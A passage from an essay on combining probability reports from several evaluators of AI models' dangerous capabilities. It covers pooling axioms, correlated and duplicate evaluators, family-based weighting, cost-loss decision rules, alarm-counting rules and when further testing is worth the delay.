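With only E and G on the panel, sensible weights are 1/2 each, and the pool is (0.25, 0.45, 0.30). When H joins, G and H together know little more than G did alone, so they should share G's half. The weights become about 1/2 for E and 1/4 each for G and H, which gives the pool (0.255, 0.44, 0.305).

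This breaks the weighted averaging axiom, because the joint panel gives the lowest cell 0.255, which is not between the 0.25 from the pool of E and G and the 0.22 from H. Changing H's figures would rarely help. Every point on the segment between H's report and the pool of E and G gives E and G equal weight, while the sensible pool gives E twice G's weight. Unless the three reports lie on one line, the sensible pool cannot be on that segment.

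The sensible pool leaves the segment because of how it uses H's report. Under the axiom, a new evaluator can only pull the pool towards their own report. But H's report is more useful as a second reading from G's instruments, which helps to cancel the random part of G's error. The pool therefore moves by a quarter of the difference between H's report and G's, and this movement need not be towards H's report.

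Exact copies also cause problems. Suppose H submits G's report word for word, and the team gives equal weight to each distinct report. The average for the highest cell is 0.225 for D and G, and 0.30 for E and H. The full panel's three distinct reports, from D, E and G, average 0.217 for that cell, which is lower than either pair's figure. The full panel should count G's findings only once, as each pair does.

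The axiom is reasonable only if the sub-panels are disjoint, because otherwise someone counts twice. D and G have no member in common with E and H, so the condition formally holds, but both pairs contain the same findings. The axiom treats sub-panels as separate if they have different members, which is misleading when some members are near-copies of others.

### The most accurate weights

The sensible weights follow from a short calculation. Suppose two evaluators estimate the same quantity, such as how much a model raises novices' success rate. Their estimates are unbiased, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the errors have a correlation of r. If the first evaluator has weight w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

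w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)rσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

w = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

For a larger panel, let V be the covariance matrix. The best weights are proportional to the row sums of V's inverse. For E, G and H, with equal variances and only G and H correlated, E's weight is (1 + r)/(3 + r), and G and H split the rest equally. E's weight is 1/3 when r is zero, 0.49 when r is 0.9, and approaches 1/2 as H becomes a perfect copy of G. Any positive correlation gives E more weight than G, though they would get equal weights in a panel of just those two, so even a mild correlation is incompatible with fixed weights.

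Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, built a model of this kind for whole distributions and found the combined distribution "quite sensitive" to the degree of dependence. The table shows how sensitive the weights are to dependence when the standard deviation is 1 for E's errors and 2 for G's.

| Correlation | E's weight | G's weight | Variance of the combined error |
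|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 |

A negative weight puts the combined estimate outside the range of the two reports. If E estimates a rise of 10 percentage points and G estimates 13, weights of 1.33 and −0.33 give 9. The result is below both because, at a correlation of 0.8, G's errors usually go in the same direction as E's and are on average 1.6 times as large. If G is above E, both are probably too high, and the best guess is that E is too high by a third of the gap. In this model, G's weight is negative whenever the correlation exceeds σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.5 here.

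The effective number of evaluators comes from Clemen and Winkler's model in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), as Broomell and Budescu explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009). Clemen and Winkler found that the upper bounds on such panels' precision are "remarkably low", and that even an unlimited supply of dependent sources can be worth much less than perfect information. Unequal evaluators are a partial exception. In the table, a correlation of 0.8 allows the same accuracy as no correlation, but only if the team knows the correlation and is willing to subtract G's report.

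No safety team is likely to know the correlation that well. If the true correlation were 0.5 and the team used the weights for 0.8, the variance would be 1.33, worse than copying E. The negative weight beats copying E only if the true correlation is above about 0.69. With 15 seed questions and a sample correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval is 0.49 to 0.93, and G's best weight over that range goes from roughly zero to −0.67. The problem is worse when the evaluators are near-copies. Two evaluators with standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.99 get weights of 3.8 and −2.8, and a team that mixed up which was slightly more accurate would swap those weights.

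Negative weights would be hard to defend even if the team could estimate them well. If G discovered a dangerous behaviour and raised its estimate from 13 to 16, the combined estimate would fall from 9 to 8. A combined probability could even be negative. With weights of 1.33 for D and −0.33 for G, D's probability of 0.05 for the highest cell and G's of 0.40 would combine to −0.07. If the team rules out negative weights and the correlation is 0.5 or more, its best choice is to give G no weight.

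A zero weight is enough to break the strict axiom, and it can be optimal even when G's work has no flaws. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* (DeGroot and Mortera, 1991) derives the best linear weights for people who start from the same distribution, see different but dependent data and want to minimise squared error. Suppose, in this setting, that G has seen only part of E's data. E's report already makes the best use of everything the two have seen, so any positive weight on G makes the pool worse whenever the reports differ. No set of strictly positive weights is therefore optimal.

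### The axioms under three kinds of dependence

In the table, an axiom holds if some pool suited to the situation satisfies it. Each entry considers one axiom alone, so two axioms that hold in the same column may require different pools. "Partly shared evidence" means that evaluators interpret their evidence correctly, but some results are common to several of them and others are private. A "shared blind spot" is an error that affects every report in the same way, such as one caused by a weak elicitation method that everyone uses.

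| Axiom | Partly shared evidence | Near-copies | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict weighted averaging | fails | fails | holds |
| Weighted averaging | holds only if evidence is nested | fails | holds |
| Continuity | holds | holds | holds |
| Unanimity | fails | holds | fails |
| Event-wise independence | fails | holds | fails |
| External Bayesianity | holds if the pool also uses priors | holds | holds |

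Evidence is nested if the evaluators can be ordered so that each has seen everything the next has seen. The right pool then equals the best-informed evaluator's report, which the non-strict axiom allows. Unanimity, event-wise independence and external Bayesianity also hold. Without nesting, the right pool multiplies separate pieces of evidence and rescales, so a cell's probability depends on the reports for the other cells.

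For continuity under partly shared evidence, the description of an evaluator has to include what they have seen, because two evaluators with identical reports may add very different amounts of information. With near-copies, the weights change smoothly with the correlation if G and H split their weight evenly, although minimum-variance weights can jump. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi define continuity for replacing one evaluator with a similar one, so their condition doesn't apply to comparisons between panels of different sizes. An equally weighted linear pool satisfies it, yet gives G and H two thirds of the total weight however alike they become. If H's work became identical to G's and the team removed it as a duplicate, their combined share would suddenly fall to a half.

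Unanimity still holds when some evaluators are near-copies of others, because the weights still sum to one. Event-wise independence holds if the weights depend only on who is on the panel. It fails if the team detects copies by comparing the evaluators' reports, because a change in one cell can then alter the weights in every cell.

A blind spot that all the evaluators share is harder to notice. Suppose seed questions show that every evaluator gives the highest cell too little probability, and the team corrects this by multiplying that cell by three and rescaling. A unanimous report of (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) becomes about (0.29, 0.29, 0.43), so unanimity fails, as it should. Event-wise independence fails because of the rescaling. The averaging axioms still hold if the team corrects every report and then averages them, and they also hold if the team corrects nothing. These axioms only compare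 pooled reports with one another, so an error common to all the reports does not violate them.

External Bayesianity holds with near-copies because the logarithmic pool can use weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. It also holds with a blind spot, because multiplying a cell by a fixed correction doesn't interfere with updating. For separate evidence, Dietrich also gives the pool each evaluator's prior, meaning their probabilities before seeing private evidence. Suppose the three evaluators with independent results all see a new public result that doubles the odds. Their prior odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and their reported odds from 3:4 to 3:2. Multiplying the three reported odds and dividing twice by the prior odds gives 13.5, double the earlier 27/4. If the team kept using the old prior, it would get 54, because it would count the public result three times.

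Including priors also makes the pooled probability the same whether a new result reaches one evaluator or all of them, so a team should ask its evaluators for their probabilities before and after testing.

Agreement can be misleading even without copied evidence. E and G agreed that a model had a 0.09 chance of having both skill and judgement, although they disagreed about each. Hill (2023), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, calls such agreement spurious and proposes asking people how confident they are in each of their beliefs. The group then keeps the firmly held beliefs, if these are compatible, and sets the weaker ones aside. If E were confident only that the model had at least a 0.8 chance of having the skill, and G only that it had at least a 0.8 chance of having the judgement, the group would keep both beliefs. Together these imply at least a 0.6 chance that the model has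 both skill and judgement, far above the 0.09 they each reported.

### What ranks repair, and unknown correlation

Ranking the evaluators solves the problem of nested evidence. In the example where G has seen both D's result and E's, ranking G first gives the correct 0.69. But if G abstains, D's and E's separate results should still combine to give 0.69, and every ranked pool gives 0.43.

With near-copies, the team could rank H below E and G. H then has no effect while they report, which is close to the sensible pool. If G withdraws, H becomes the only source of the findings that G's methods produce, but it still has no effect because E outranks it. The highest cell gets E's 0.20, whereas an equal average of E and H would give it 0.31. The team wants to ignore H only when G is present and otherwise treat it as E's equal, which no fixed ranking can do. Ranking also doesn't correct a blind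 spot unless the top evaluator doesn't have it.

Relying on one evaluator is easier to justify when nobody knows how the evaluators' errors are related. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) look for the decision rule with the best guaranteed payoff over every possible correlation. In their example, a health agency must decide whether to treat patients who are equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treating a Covid patient gains 30, and treating a flu patient loses 20. Coughs occur in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients. Fevers occur in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Nobody has studied the two symptoms together.

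Treating everyone with a cough yields 8.5 on average, and treating everyone without a fever yields 6.5. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that no rule using both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. Each symptom lets the agency achieve certain combinations of treatment rates for Covid and flu patients. Under the worst correlation, an agency that knows both symptoms can achieve only mixtures of those combinations. The best mixture is always at a corner of the set of these mixtures, and the agency can reach each corner using a single symptom.

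The result holds for any choice between two options when there are two possible states, as when a team with one threshold decides whether to apply one package of safeguards. It resembles a strict hierarchy, except that the best source depends on the decision. When the agency adds a separate treatment for flu, it should decide whether to use that treatment based on fever. Using each symptom for its own treatment guarantees 17, compared with 15 for using either symptom for both. A safety team might similarly use one evaluator to decide on filters and another to decide on security, whereas a ranked pool would use the same evaluator for both.

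With two states and more than two options, the team never needs more evaluators than the number of options minus one, and it may ignore an evaluator who is fairly good at every comparison but best at none. With three states, one evaluator may not be enough even for two options.

Some of the lost axioms also hold again when the correlation is unknown. With two states, at least one rule with the best worst-case guarantee always stays between the most and least cautious actions that individual sources recommend, so it follows the sources when they are unanimous. The case against unanimity therefore depends on a reason to think that the evidence is separate. Without one, staying between the reports is a reasonable precaution against double counting.

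If three evaluators had independent evidence, that precaution would keep their combined estimate at 0.43 when the right answer was 0.87. The guarantee also requires accurate error rates for each source, which evaluators of dangerous capabilities rarely have. Less extreme methods either assume a limit on how strong the correlation might be or look for the pattern of evidence most likely to have produced the reports. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) attributes methods of both kinds to Levy and Razin, and warns that models which assume a specific form of dependence can do badly when the form is wrong.

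### Modelling the reports together

With enough data, a team could estimate how its evaluators' reports vary with the truth and with one another, then calculate the joint probability directly. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) tested such a model on the reports of 85 people for 180 questions. The model gives each forecaster a skill level and each question a difficulty level, and forecasters' errors are correlated partly because a hard question is hard for everyone. It was more accurate than methods that assume independence, which were overconfident.

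This is good evidence that modelling dependence can help, but no team has 180 capability thresholds with known answers. Even the simple minimum-variance method needs estimates of 10 standard deviations and 45 correlations for a panel of ten. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* (Soule, Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick, 2024) suggests that errors in estimating skill and correlation explain why simple averages often do better when data are scarce. It offers a method that accounts for skill while reducing these errors. For most capability panels, I expect roughly grouping similar evaluators to be safer than estimating every correlation.

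### Pooling within families

Near-copies break the averaging axiom because sub-panels with no common member can still contain the same findings. A team can avoid this by treating each group of similar evaluators as one unit. It divides all its possible evaluators into families, for example by shared tests and methods, and gives each family F a fixed positive weight W(F). On any panel, it pools each family's reports into one, then averages these family reports using the weights W(F).

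This pool satisfies the strict weighted averaging axiom for any two disjoint sub-panels that do not split a family, meaning that no family has members in both. To prove it, let W(A) be the total weight of the families represented in sub-panel A, and W(B) the total for B. Each family in the joint panel has all its reporting members on one side, so its family report is the same in the joint panel as in that sub-panel. The weighted family reports from A add up to W(A)f(A), and those from B to W(B)f(B). Since no family appears in both, the joint panel's total weight is W(A) + W(B), and

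f(A ∪ B) = [W(A) f(A) + W(B) f(B)] / [W(A) + W(B)].

Both weights are positive, so the joint report lies strictly between the two sub-panels' reports whenever they differ. Sub-panel consistency therefore holds for these sub-panels.

Suppose D and E each form their own family, with weights 1 and 2, and G and H share a family with weight 2. Averaging G and H equally gives a family report of (0.21, 0.38, 0.41). The full pool then assigns 0.254 to the highest cell, almost the same as the 0.25 before H joined. If H had its own weight of 2 instead, this would rise to 0.299, mostly because G's methods would count twice.

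The proof works for any rule within the family. It also allows a family's weight to depend on which of its members report, but not on anyone outside the family. If families are independent and their members are equally accurate and equally correlated, the most accurate weight for a family is its effective number of evaluators. Two members with a correlation of 0.5 would count as 1.33 evaluators, and two with a correlation of 0.9 as 1.05.

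It is hard to decide which evaluators belong in the same family. Company names are a poor guide for AI judges, since Kohli found almost as much correlation between model families as within them. Shared tests, model snapshots and sources of information are probably better criteria. For example, METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 might belong in Anthropic's family because so much of its evidence came from Anthropic. But an evaluator may share tests with one organisation and a model snapshot with another, in which case separate families can't represent both connections.

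A developer who disliked G's findings could also exploit the families by funding a milder imitator. If H claimed to replicate G's work but gave the highest cell only 0.05, an equal average within the family would lower the full pool from 0.25 to 0.18. The team can prevent this by ranking G first within the family and using H's report only when G has none, which the proof permits. Unlike with a ranking of the whole panel, H still counts fully alongside E when G is absent.

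A strict boundary between families can make weights jump when an evaluator's methods change slightly. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes weights that change gradually with similarity, mainly for social media, where a campaign can post thousands of variations of one claim. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) applies the same idea to overlapping tasks in a benchmark. The method groups items at many similarity cutoffs, gives each group an equal share at each cutoff, and averages the results.

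For example, suppose the team scores the difference between evaluators' methods from 0 to 1. G and H differ by 0.1, E differs from both by 0.8, and the team considers cutoffs from 0 to 0.5. At cutoffs below 0.1, all three evaluators are separate and each has a weight of 1/3. At the other cutoffs, E has a weight of 1/2 and G and H share the other 1/2. Averaging over the cutoffs gives E a weight of 0.47 and G and H 0.27 each. As H's methods diverged from G's, the weights would move smoothly towards 1/3.

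Under this method, adding a near-copy of an evaluator mainly redistributes weight among similar evaluators and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. However, the method ignores evaluators' quality, and the team has to choose how to measure the differences between them. The measure should compare their methods and evidence, because comparing their reports would penalise independent evaluators for reaching the same correct answer.

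Grouping evaluators into families or weighting them by similarity can't add up their separate evidence, so they would still have to exchange their results or give the team their priors. Neither method can correct a blind spot that every family shares, so the team also needs evaluators who work differently. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, similarly argues that one can either account for the dependence between trained models or train them to be more independent. A safety team could ask one evaluator to build new tests and another to use different elicitation methods, instead of paying both to repeat the same evaluation.

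## From a pooled probability to a decision

The weighted pool of D, E and G gives the highest cell a probability of 0.25. Whether this justifies stronger safeguards depends on what the safeguards cost and how much harm they would prevent. Weather forecasters use a simple model of this choice for people deciding whether to protect themselves against a storm, and it applies equally well to capability thresholds.

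### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that safeguards cost C whether or not the model is dangerous, and that they prevent a loss of L if it has crossed the threshold. Let q be the probability that it has. The team pays C if it applies the safeguards and expects to lose qL if it does not. Applying them is therefore cheaper on average whenever qL > C, or

q > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost ratio. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss from bad weather. The precaution is worth taking when the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds 0.1.

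L includes only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they cost 14 units and prevent half of a harm of 100 units, the cost ratio is 14/50, or 0.28. At that ratio, the safeguards are worth applying under the pool that ranks E and G above D (0.30), but not under the weighted pool (0.25) or the logarithmic pool (0.22).

Either decision is a small mistake relative to L if the other pool is right. If the right probability is 0.30 and the team does nothing, it saves 0.28L but expects to lose 0.30L. The error therefore costs 0.02L on average, which is still a lot of money when L is in the billions. A wrong decision costs more the further the right probability is from the cost ratio.

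The choice between pools matters only if the cost ratio falls between their results. D, the least worried evaluator, gives the highest cell 0.05, so every weighted or ranked pool of these reports supports the safeguards at any ratio below 0.05. The team should estimate the ratio first, because for a catastrophic loss it could easily be 0.01, and the weights would then not affect the decision. The logarithmic pool needs more care, because D could bring it down to 0.07 by reporting 0.0001 and so prevent the safeguards alone if the ratio were 0.10.

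### Where to put caution

A team that regards a missed danger as much worse than a needless restriction can give L a higher value, which lowers the cost ratio, or ask evaluators for the highest probability they find plausible. Both methods make the team act sooner, but inflating the probabilities has side effects.

Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), described these effects in American cancer regulation, where agencies chose cautious assumptions at each step of a risk estimate. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each one, the estimate is 32 times too high, even though each doubling may look reasonable by itself. An evaluator could make the same mistake when multiplying the chances that a novice completes each step of a dangerous project.

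Unequal inflation can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. Similarly, a developer could put too much of its effort into biological risks if its biology evaluators inflated their figures and its cybersecurity evaluators did not. Nichols and Zeckhauser add that policymakers who learn that estimates are inflated may start to discount them, and nobody then knows how much caution remains.

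Their example of two chemicals shows that planning for the worst case can even increase the risk. One chemical gives cancer to 1 in 10,000 people a year. The other is probably harmless, but has a 5% chance of giving cancer to 1 in 1,000. The second chemical's worst case is worse, but a person exposed to it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting cancer, half the chance from the first.

A safety team has further reasons to want evaluators not to inflate their probabilities. The same report may guide several decisions with different cost ratios, and a probability inflated for one decision would distort the others. Evaluators who inflate their probabilities out of caution will also look miscalibrated on seed questions, so their reports may get less weight in the pool.

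Evaluators who give only a verdict have to choose a cost ratio themselves. E's probability of 0.20 gives a verdict of "crossed" at a ratio of 0.10 and "not crossed" at 0.28. Many philosophers and statisticians argue that risk assessors are obliged to weigh the consequences of error even when they choose a model or a parameter. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, replies that this argument relies on a picture of science as a series of decisions to accept or reject hypotheses, which he considers a poor model of how scientists do or should reason. An evaluator who reports 0.20 can leave most of the weighing of consequences to the team, but still has to decide how to treat a doubtful test result.

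The opposite practice also has defenders. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* is an appendix that one member of a scientific committee wrote for the members who favoured cautious assumptions. It points out that someone with a plane to catch does not want a best estimate of the journey time, because arriving ten minutes late is much worse than arriving ten minutes early. The cost-loss rule can handle that preference, but it has more trouble with the appendix's next argument, that only the assessors know which possibilities a cautious decision would have to guard against. Without that knowledge, a manager who adds the same safety margin to every best estimate will be too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others.

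The appendix also warns that "best estimates" are often too low. If the median estimate of a risk is X, and the uncertainty is a factor of ten in either direction, the mean is about 14X, because a few very high possible values raise it. An evaluator who reported the median increase in novices' success rate could understate the average increase in the same way. This matters less for the probability of a cell, which should already account for the extreme possibilities. Evaluators can address the main concern raised in the appendix by reporting their probability and separately describing the worst plausible case.

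The case for building caution into the reports is strongest when nobody can agree on the costs. A developer's and a government institute's estimates of the loss from an engineered epidemic might differ a hundredfold, leaving them with no common cost ratio. They might still agree to treat a model as dangerous until the evidence rules this out, much as Anthropic does for CB-1. But such a convention implies a ratio. If the team acts whenever the pooled probability is above 0.05, it treats the safeguards as worthwhile if they cost up to a twentieth of the loss. Stating this cutoff gives the same protection as inflating the reports and keeps the reports usable for other decisions.

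Averaging the evaluators' values along with their probabilities would not solve the problem. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit. E thinks the probability is 0.10 and the preventable loss is 9, while G thinks the probability is 0.60 and the loss is 1.5. Each expects the safeguards to prevent a loss of 0.9, which is less than they cost, so both oppose them. But the average probability is 0.35 and the average loss is 5.25, giving an expected loss of about 1.8, so the group favours them. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by Philippe Mongin that no rule for pooling probabilities into a single set can always avoid such reversals when people's values differ. It is simpler if whoever is responsible for the decision sets one cost ratio and asks evaluators only for probabilities.

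### What the wrong pool costs

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, used simulations to measure how much worse a badly chosen pool performs. In each simulation, two sources gave probabilities for a yes-or-no question. The researchers specified how the reports and the answer were generated, so they could calculate the right joint probability in every round. They applied different pools to the same pairs of reports over 100,000 rounds.

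The table shows how much predictive accuracy each pool lost compared with the right probability, in bits per round. After ten rounds at a loss of 0.089 bits per round, someone betting on the pool's probabilities would have about 54% of the wealth of someone betting on the right ones.

| How the reports arose | Equal average | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of the two reports applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
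| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, both sources overconfident | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

The overconfident sources reported log-odds twice as large as their evidence justified. Across these three cases, the logarithmic pool has the smallest worst loss, which is some reason to prefer it when a team doesn't know how its reports arose.

These differences disappear if the team only asks whether the pooled probability is above 1/2. The multiplicative pool of two reports is above 1/2 when p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which simplifies to p₁ + p₂ > 1. The logarithmic pool has the same condition, because its inequality only takes the square root of both sides, and so does the average. A test that scored only the verdicts at 1/2 could not distinguish the three pools.

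This agreement requires equal weights and a multiplicative pool with no correction for the starting probability. In the earlier case of two evaluators who each moved from 5% to 34%, the corrected pool gives 84% and the average gives 34%. The agreement can also fail with three reports. For reports of 0.99, 0.25 and 0.25, the average is just below 1/2, but the logarithmic pool gives 0.69.

At other cutoffs, even two equally weighted reports can lead to different decisions. Tammet and colleagues simulated a system that could release a possibly faulty answer or send it for review. On a scale where releasing a faulty answer is a loss of 1, averaging led to a loss of 0.182 per round with independent evidence and a cost ratio of 0.2, compared with a minimum of 0.165. They describe these figures as losses beyond those of perfect foresight, but the figures must be total losses, because half the answers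 were faulty and reviewing every answer would add only 0.10 to the loss under perfect foresight.

Reviewing everything would give a total loss of 0.20. The two reports can therefore reduce the loss by 0.035 per round, but averaging them loses about half of that reduction because it sends too many sound answers for review. For example, if both reports are 0.30, the average is 0.30 and the system sends the answer for review, but the correct probability is 0.16.

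Multiplying every evaluator's log-odds by a single factor can correct the logarithmic pool if the evidence is entirely separate or entirely shared. The right factor is 1 for separate evidence and 0.5 for identical evidence. When each source had one shared observation and one private one, the best factor was 0.6, and even that left a loss of 0.044 bits per round.

This is because the right correction varies from case to case. Suppose the starting odds are even, a shared result multiplies the odds of a crossing by four, and each evaluator also has a private result that divides them by three. Both report odds of 4 to 3, or 57%. Together they have one result in favour and two against, so the right odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. No positive factor can turn two reports above 50% into an answer below 50%.

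All these simulations involve two sources whose relationship the researchers knew exactly. The results show that the choice of pool can noticeably affect decisions, but not how large the effect would be for a real panel of evaluators.

### Counting alarms

If evaluators report only verdicts, the team has to decide how many alarms justify action. Consider five evaluators who each miss 30% of models that have crossed the threshold and raise a false alarm for 10% of those that have not. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the expected cost of any warning rule, which for a single model is

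s(1 − H)L + C[sH + (1 − s)F],

where s is the share of models that have crossed, H is the share of those that the rule detects and F is its false alarm rate. The first term is the loss from missed crossings and the second is the cost of safeguards. The table uses s = 0.20 and L = 1.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost at ratio 0.01 | Cost at ratio 0.05 | Cost at ratio 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
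| Any alarm, independent errors | 0.2% | 41% | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.148 |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 3% | 8% | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.079 |
| Majority, independent errors | 16% | 0.9% | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.081 |
| Any of the three, fully correlated errors | 30% | 10% | 0.062 | 0.071 | 0.122 |
| Always apply safeguards | 0% | 100% | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.280 |

With independent errors, the any-alarm rule is best only at the lowest ratio. If one of the five evaluators raises an alarm, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 2%, which is enough to act on at a ratio of 0.01 but not at 0.05. If two raise an alarm, the probability is 31%, which is enough at 0.28. The majority rule is best only at ratios above 0.28.

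With fully correlated errors, the five evaluators always agree, so every rule performs like a single evaluator. Even when none of the five reports a crossing, the probability that the model has crossed is about 8%. At a ratio of 0.05, the team should therefore apply the safeguards whatever the evaluators report.

The any-alarm rule does worst when the evaluators share their misses but make false alarms independently. Weak elicitation would produce roughly this pattern. In this case, the rule misses 30% of crossings and raises a false alarm for 41% of harmless models. A team that adopts it for safety may get more false alarms without catching any additional dangerous models.

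False alarms also matter more when crossings are rare. If only 1% of models have crossed and the cost ratio is 0.05, the any-alarm rule has an expected loss of about 0.021 per model even with independent errors, about twice that of never applying safeguards. The two-alarm rule has an expected loss of only 0.005.

Some teams will accept a higher average cost to avoid a disastrous run of losses. Stephenson considers 30 independent events, each with a 1 in 30 chance, and precautions that cost a tenth of the loss. For the forecasting system in his example, a false alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average loss, but a rate of 23% is best for limiting extreme total losses. But people may stop complying with warnings after too many false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that when this happens, the best cutoff for a warning can be higher than the cost ratio. A developer's staff might start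 looking for exemptions if four in ten harmless models were heavily restricted.

### What a single number hides

A unanimous panel can produce the same pooled probability as D, E and G, and a team that trusts both pools should make the same decision in either case. But the two panels differ in how much the team could gain from further inquiry.

The weighted average treats exactly one report as right, with probability 0.2 for D's and 0.4 each for E's and G's. At a cost ratio of 0.28, the team would not apply the safeguards. If it then learned that G's 0.40 was right, it would apply them and save 0.12L on average. G's report has a 0.4 probability of being right, so finding out which report is right is worth up to 0.048L in advance. For the unanimous panel it is worth nothing, because every report leads to the same decision.

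The team can preserve the disagreement by reporting a range. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss several rules for deciding from a set of probabilities. Under one of them, maximality, the team rejects an option only if another is better on every probability in the set. For D, E and G the range is 0.05 to 0.40, so at a ratio of 0.28 the rule permits both using the safeguards and not using them. At a ratio of 0.03 the team must use them, and at 0.50 it must reject them. A range therefore quickly shows whether the disagreement affects the decision.

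A more cautious rule, Γ-maximin, selects the option with the best worst case. Applying the safeguards has an expected loss of 0.28L at every probability in the range, while doing nothing could have an expected loss of 0.40L, so the rule selects the safeguards. In this kind of decision, Γ-maximin amounts to the any-alarm rule and is just as vulnerable to exaggeration. Elkin and Pettigrew warn that a single extremist could stretch the range to about 0.01 to 0.99, which would give the team almost no information.

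A record of dissent is usually more informative. It can include each evaluator's probability, their main evidence and what would change their mind. The team can also calculate how much each report alone would have to change to reverse the decision. To raise the weighted pool from 0.25 to 0.28, G would have to report 0.475 instead of 0.40, E 0.275 instead of 0.20, or D 0.20 instead of 0.05. The changes for E and G are small, so a reader can see that the decision was close.

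Evaluators could also say how confident they are. G might be unsure of 0.40 but confident that the probability is at least 0.30, which is still above the cost ratio. Hill cites psychological research showing that, in many fields, people tend to be more confident in their judgements when they are correct. This may not hold for capability evaluators and would need checking, but their confidence would at least help the team decide whose evidence to examine first.

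### When to test further

Doctors often choose between treating a patient, doing nothing and ordering another test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two cutoffs for this choice, based on the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should neither treat nor test below the lower cutoff, and should treat without testing above the upper one. Testing is worthwhile only between them, where the expected benefit of a better treatment decision justifies the test's cost and risk.

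The same calculation works for a capability threshold. Let c be the cost ratio and t the cost of waiting for the test, as a share of L. The test detects a share H of crossings and has a false alarm rate of F. Testing first is better than doing nothing if

q > (t + cF) / (H(1 − c) + cF),

and better than applying the safeguards at once if

q < (c(1 − F) − t) / (c(1 − F) + (1 − c)(1 − H)).

If a test misses 30% of crossings and has a 10% false-alarm rate, the cost ratio is 0.28, and the delay cost is 0.02L, then testing further is the best choice between the cutoffs of 0.09 and 0.50. The weighted pool's 0.25 and the ranked pool's 0.30 both fall in this range, so the team should test further whichever pool it uses. The test is worth a delay cost of up to about 0.105L at 0.25 and about 0.11L at 0.30.

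Many capability tests produce scores or ratings, which contain more information than a pass or fail. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that reducing such results to yes or no in the two-cutoff model leads to too little testing. With a graded test, the team should therefore test over a wider range of probabilities than these formulas give.

The downside of delay depends on what happens to the model in the meantime. If the developer holds it back, users lose the benefits of an earlier release. If the model is already in use without safeguards, each week of testing adds a week of possible harm. The developer could also apply the safeguards provisionally and remove them if the result is reassuring. If a year of safeguards means a loss of 0.28L, a month means a loss of at most about 0.023L, far less than the test is worth here.

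But these figures assume that the new test's errors are independent of the earlier ones. An alarm from an independent test would raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.70, and the absence of an alarm would lower it to 0.10. An alarm from a close copy of G's test might raise it only to 0.27, which is still below the cost ratio. No result could then change the decision, so the test would not be worth any delay.
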